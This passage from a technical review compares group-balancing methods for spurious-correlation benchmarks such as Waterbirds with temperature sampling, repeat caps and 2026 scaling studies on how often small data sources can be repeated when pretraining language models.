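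Small departures from balance might still be worthwhile when the small groups would otherwise repeat. If a Waterbirds sampler took 64.5 per cent of its draws from the majority groups, each waterbird on land would come up about 34 times as often as each landbird on land, compared with 62.5 times with balanced sampling. The model of Pan and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.4 points in worst-group accuracy, but it assumes unlimited data, so the prediction leaves out any benefit from less memorisation.

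Their main practical proposal concerns data collection. They estimate how clearly each feature separates the data, then use those estimates to calculate which change in the group sizes would raise accuracy fastest. This change often differs from moving straight towards equal groups.

### How the methods compare

The table describes each method on Waterbirds. The second column compares how often the model sees a waterbird-on-land image with how often it sees a landbird-on-land image that is still in use.

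| Method | Relative exposure | Data left unused | Training cost | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced sampling | 62.5 to 1 | None, given enough epochs | One full run | Groups, in training and validation |
| Subsampling | 1 to 1 | 95% | Short epochs, often many of them | Groups, in training and validation |
| Progressive Data Expansion | About 1 to 1 | 94% at the best epoch | About 9 epochs, with more settings to tune | Groups, in training and validation |
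| Mixture balancing of classes | 2 to 1 | 30% | One run per ratio tried | Classes |
| Deep feature reweighting | 1 to 1 in both stages | None for the features | One ERM run and a linear fit | Groups, in the retraining and validation data |
| Influence-based weights | 1 to 1, with unequal weights | None | One ERM run and repeated linear fits | Groups, in the target and validation data |
| Batches in proportion to group size | 1 to 1, with unequal weights | None | One pass in theory | Groups, in training |

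Mixture balancing can work without group labels, even for choosing the ratio. LaBonte and colleagues found that choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy gave the same result as choosing it by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

Accuracy is harder to compare because tuning differs so much between papers. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 85.5 per cent worst-group accuracy in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments but 70.0 per cent in Deng and colleagues'. That gap is larger than any difference between the balancing methods on this dataset. Progressive Data Expansion reached 90.3 per cent on Waterbirds, only about one point above the best subsampling result, but its lead on CelebA is about five points.

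Of these methods, only those that train the features with ERM use all the majority data without repeating or upweighting the small groups at that stage. They do not show whether balanced training of the whole network could produce better features if memorisation were controlled.

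## Does the same thing happen when language models are trained on sources of unequal size?

Language models overfit small sources of text that they see too often, sometimes before they have finished learning from large ones. But fresh text from a large source makes this repetition safer, whereas Deng and colleagues attribute the harm to majority data that the model has not seen. The language model experiments also do not test whether models rely on a spurious feature.

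### Sampling temperature

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Here the groups are the sources of its training text, such as languages or subject areas, which vary greatly in size. For example, mC4, a collection of web text, has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili.

Developers often set each source's share of the draws with a sampling temperature $T$. If source $i$ contains $n_i$ examples, its share is

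$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, each source's share of the samples is proportional to its size. The shares become more equal as $T$ rises, and group-balanced sampling is the limit as $T \to \infty$.

In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. The table applies the formula to 40.6 million draws, or one epoch.

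| Temperature | Romanian share of draws | Exposures per Romanian pair | Exposures per French pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 13.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 30.1% | 20.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 48.9% | 33.1 | 0.5 |

At $T = 100$, the sampler draws each Romanian pair 64 times as often as each French pair, close to the ratio of 62.5 for Waterbirds. At $T = 5$, the ratio is 29.

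### Repeat caps and the order of training

Temperature sampling became common in multilingual translation. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used $T = 5$ for a single model covering many languages. The model did better than separate models for each language pair on pairs with little data, and worse on pairs with a lot. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) also varied the temperature used to choose the model's vocabulary of word pieces. Higher values helped some smaller languages, such as Mongolian and Zulu, but the temperature used for the training data mattered much more.

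Temperature sampling does not limit how often a small source repeats, because the count keeps rising as training goes on. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, proposed capping the number of passes through each language's text. They found that the cap outperformed temperature sampling, and that the advantage persisted in larger models. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained models on the large sources first and then on a mixture of large and small ones. This worked better than fixed sampling weights in both translation and language modelling.

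Li, Xu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Cooldown, which starts at $T = 5$ and drops to $T = 1$ halfway through training. They trained models to translate from English and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores for three languages with a million sentence pairs each and for four with 76,000 to 294,000. These averages are calculated from the scores for each language, because the paper's own averages for the small languages do not match those scores.

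| Method | Large languages | Small languages |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| $T = 5$ | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| $T = 100$ | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Repeat cap | 26.7 | 35.6 |
| Large languages first | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| Cooldown | 28.0 | 36.1 |

Cooldown kept most of the gain on the small languages and lost almost nothing on the large ones. The effect of repetition varied among the small languages. Between $T = 1$ and $T = 100$, the score for Uyghur fell from 10.8 to 9.1, while the score for Kazakh, which had about the same amount of data, rose from 22.4 to 27.6.

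The experiment with French and Romanian comes closest to the sequence Deng and colleagues describe. At temperatures of 3 and 5, the model began to overfit Romanian before it converged on French. Weighting the loss instead of repeating examples gave noisier gradients and slower convergence, as in the theory for images, but both methods eventually reached the same validation loss.

Researchers agree less about the best order. Li, Xu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 worked better for Romanian than raising it from 1 to 5, although one heading in their paper states the reverse. *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) raised the temperature from 1 to 5 over five epochs and found gains over a constant 5 for large and small languages. Both results could be right, since either schedule repeats the small sources less than a constant temperature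 of 5 does.

Less repetition cannot explain all of Cooldown's gains, though. On mC4, Cooldown reached a loss of 2.56 on Chinese, compared with 3.14 at a constant $T = 5$. The Chinese source has 39 billion tokens, so at $T = 5$ it would start to repeat only after about 200 billion tokens of training. A run of 100,000 steps would need 2 million tokens per step to reach that point. The improvement on Chinese therefore probably has another cause, such as the change in how much English the model sees.

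### How many repeats are best?

Experiments from 2026 measure the effect of repetition more directly by mixing a small source with abundant web text, varying the number of passes through the small source, and tracking the loss on new text from it. Many developers had treated four passes as the limit because of a 2023 result by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated the whole training set.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters in more than 2,000 runs. In the main experiments, they mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German with English text that never repeated. The loss on new German text first fell and then, if the German text repeated often enough, rose again. The number of repeats determined when the rise began, so a share of German that was safe with a large German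 source could be harmful with a small one.

The best number of repeats grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far above the old limit. Results for French, Swahili and mathematical text were similar. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance for repeats to the steady supply of fresh English text, which limits how closely the model fits the German text.

They describe the falling value of repeated text with a formula. After $r$ passes, a source of $n$ tokens is worth

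$$n\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

tokens of fresh text, where $r_1$ is fitted to the data. If $r_1$ were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth about 9.5 passes of fresh text. In this formula extra passes become worthless but never harmful, so it cannot by itself produce a rise in loss. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) addresses this by fitting separate curves to the training loss, which falls with repetition, and to the gap between training and test loss, which grows.

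Training on more varied data can work better than repeating a small set more often, even if the varied data is of lower quality. In another experiment, Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and used only the best as the small source. After 30 billion tokens of training, the top 1 per cent gave a loss of 2.80, while the next 9 per cent gave a lower loss of 2.33 because the larger source repeated less.

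### Do larger models tolerate fewer repeats?

The answer depends on whether the total amount of training text grows with the model.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of text for every model. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text and trained on up to 3.7 billion tokens in total. The best number of times to repeat the Wikipedia articles fell from about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters to about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion. A set of biomedical abstracts showed the same pattern.

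Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, tested both cases with 200 million tokens of Arabic. When models of every size trained on Arabic alone for 20 billion tokens, the best number of repeats fell steeply as model size increased. It did not fall when the researchers added English and gave larger models proportionally more text.

| Experiment | Total training text | Model sizes | Best number of repeats |
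|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Wikipedia with web text | Same for all models | 30M to 1.17B | About 24, falling to about 5 |
| Jeha and colleagues, Arabic alone | Same for all models | 150M, 380M, 600M, 1.43B | 69, 27, 21, 7 |
| Jeha and colleagues, Arabic with English | Grows with model size | 380M, 600M, 1.43B | 20, 20, 77 |
| Sedova and colleagues, 50M tokens of German with English | Grows with model size | 101M, 539M | About 19 and 20 |

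The last row is calculated from the best shares of German, 9.5 and 1.9 per cent, and assumes training on 100 tokens per parameter. The larger model's runs covered only up to about 20 repeats, so its true optimum may be higher. The figures for Arabic with English are also rough, because Jeha and colleagues tried only a few limits on the number of repeats, including 20, 50 and 100.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found both patterns in one set-up. Larger models did best with fewer repeats when the amount of text was fixed, but with slightly more when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed. A larger model memorises more readily, but with tokens per parameter fixed it is also trained on more text. In these runs the small source grew with the model, unlike the German and Arabic sources.

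The image experiments resemble the case with a fixed amount of text, since Waterbirds has the same 4,795 images however large the network is. In the image experiments too, larger networks did worse on the small groups when they trained on all the data.

The best number of repeats also depends on the subject matter. Li, Gu and colleagues found the lowest loss at 5 to 6 repeats for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number was higher for subjects with lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94, but this comes from only four subject areas. The size of the small source hardly affected the best number within the range tested.

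These numbers are well below the 15 to 20 repeats that worked for German. One possible reason is that each extra pass over the small source displaced much more fresh web text. A single pass took up 2.5 to 10 per cent of the training budget in the experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues, compared with 0.5 per cent or less for the smallest German source.

Short test runs can also lead developers to choose the wrong mixture, because a small source repeats less often in them than in the full run. Zhou and colleagues found that with a sixteenth of the full training budget, the 1.17-billion-parameter model did best when trained on Wikipedia text alone, because even then that text repeated only about twice. In the full run, the best Wikipedia share was 15 per cent. When they also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the best share in the short run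 was within 10 percentage points of the best share in the full run. This did not work for the smallest model, which had too little distinct text left to learn from.

### Can repeating a small source harm what the model learns from the rest?

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured loss on the large source instead. They took 10 per cent of all training tokens from a small pool of documents and the other 90 per cent from fresh documents in the same collection. Documents in a smaller pool therefore repeated more often, while the share of repeated text stayed the same.

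The loss on new documents was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for one with 344 million. At its worst, the larger model did only as well as one trained on fresh text with 67 per cent of the computing power. If the repeated text had simply been useless, that figure would have been closer to 90 per cent, so memorising it seems to have interfered with learning from the rest. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to six training runs.

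Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak with a linear model. A large pool that repeats only a few times has little extra influence, and a model can memorise a very small pool without changing much else. The harm is greatest for pools of intermediate size, which are influential but too large to memorise without wider changes to the model.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, cheap memorisation is itself the problem, because the memorised images stop counteracting the background.

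There is little sign that repeating training text a few times harms a model's performance on other text. When Li, Gu and colleagues replaced fresh mathematical text with text repeated two or four times, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Li, Gu and colleagues found that repetition was more harmful at low learning rates. They compared a constant learning rate with schedules that began to lower it at different points in training. The earlier the rate began to fall, the fewer repeats it took to cause harm, and the constant rate allowed the most. They suggest that a model can fit repeated examples more closely when its steps are smaller and less noisy.

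This is the opposite of what Deng and colleagues recommend for balanced training. It also does not fit the Waterbirds runs, where worst-group accuracy depended mainly on the cumulative learning rate. Lowering the rate early reduces that total, so it should have allowed more repeats. However, the schedules do not directly test slow training, because every run began at a high learning rate.

Weight decay had the same effect as in the image experiments. When Jeha and colleagues trained their largest model on Arabic alone, tuning tripled the weight decay, which raised the best number of repeats from 7 to 23 and lowered the loss from 3.09 to 3.00. Adding English text lowered the loss much more, to 2.69, without extra tuning.

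### Which parts of the argument carry over?

The first step in Deng and colleagues' explanation holds for any mixture that samples small sources more than their size warrants, because the model then sees each example from those sources more often. The second step also has good support, since language models overfit small sources that are repeated too often, and with French and Romanian this happened before the model had learned the larger source.

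Deng and colleagues' third step holds in a stronger form here than it does for images, because in most of these experiments text from the large source never repeated, so every batch contained majority data new to the model. Yet this new text did not cause the harm they predict, and it allowed the small source to be used more often.

The results probably differ because the Waterbirds groups pull the model in opposite directions, whereas learning English does not usually teach a model anything false about Arabic. In one test by Jeha and colleagues, English supplied knowledge that the Arabic text lacked, raising the largest model's accuracy on school science questions in Arabic from 31.1 to 37.4 per cent.

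The training loss also behaves differently, because a language model cannot predict every next token in unseen text, whereas an image classifier can fit all its training labels. The large source therefore keeps contributing to the gradient whether or not the model has memorised the small one. If the large source dominated the gradient late in training, that would not be evidence of the problem that Deng and colleagues describe.

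A rise in loss on new German text shows that the model has fitted its German training text too closely, not that it has begun to apply a misleading rule from English. Testing for a misleading rule would require a feature that appears in both sources and predicts the next words correctly in the large source but wrongly in the small one. Language models can have this problem in classification, as the collapse on CivilComments showed, but the experiments on pretraining mixtures do not test for it.

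This difference limits which remedies can transfer to images. If a Waterbirds sampler capped exposures at 20 per image and dropped each group once it reached the cap, the waterbirds on land would disappear before the end of the first epoch and the landbirds on water soon afterwards. Every remaining image would show a bird on its usual background, and nothing in training would discourage the model from relying on the background.
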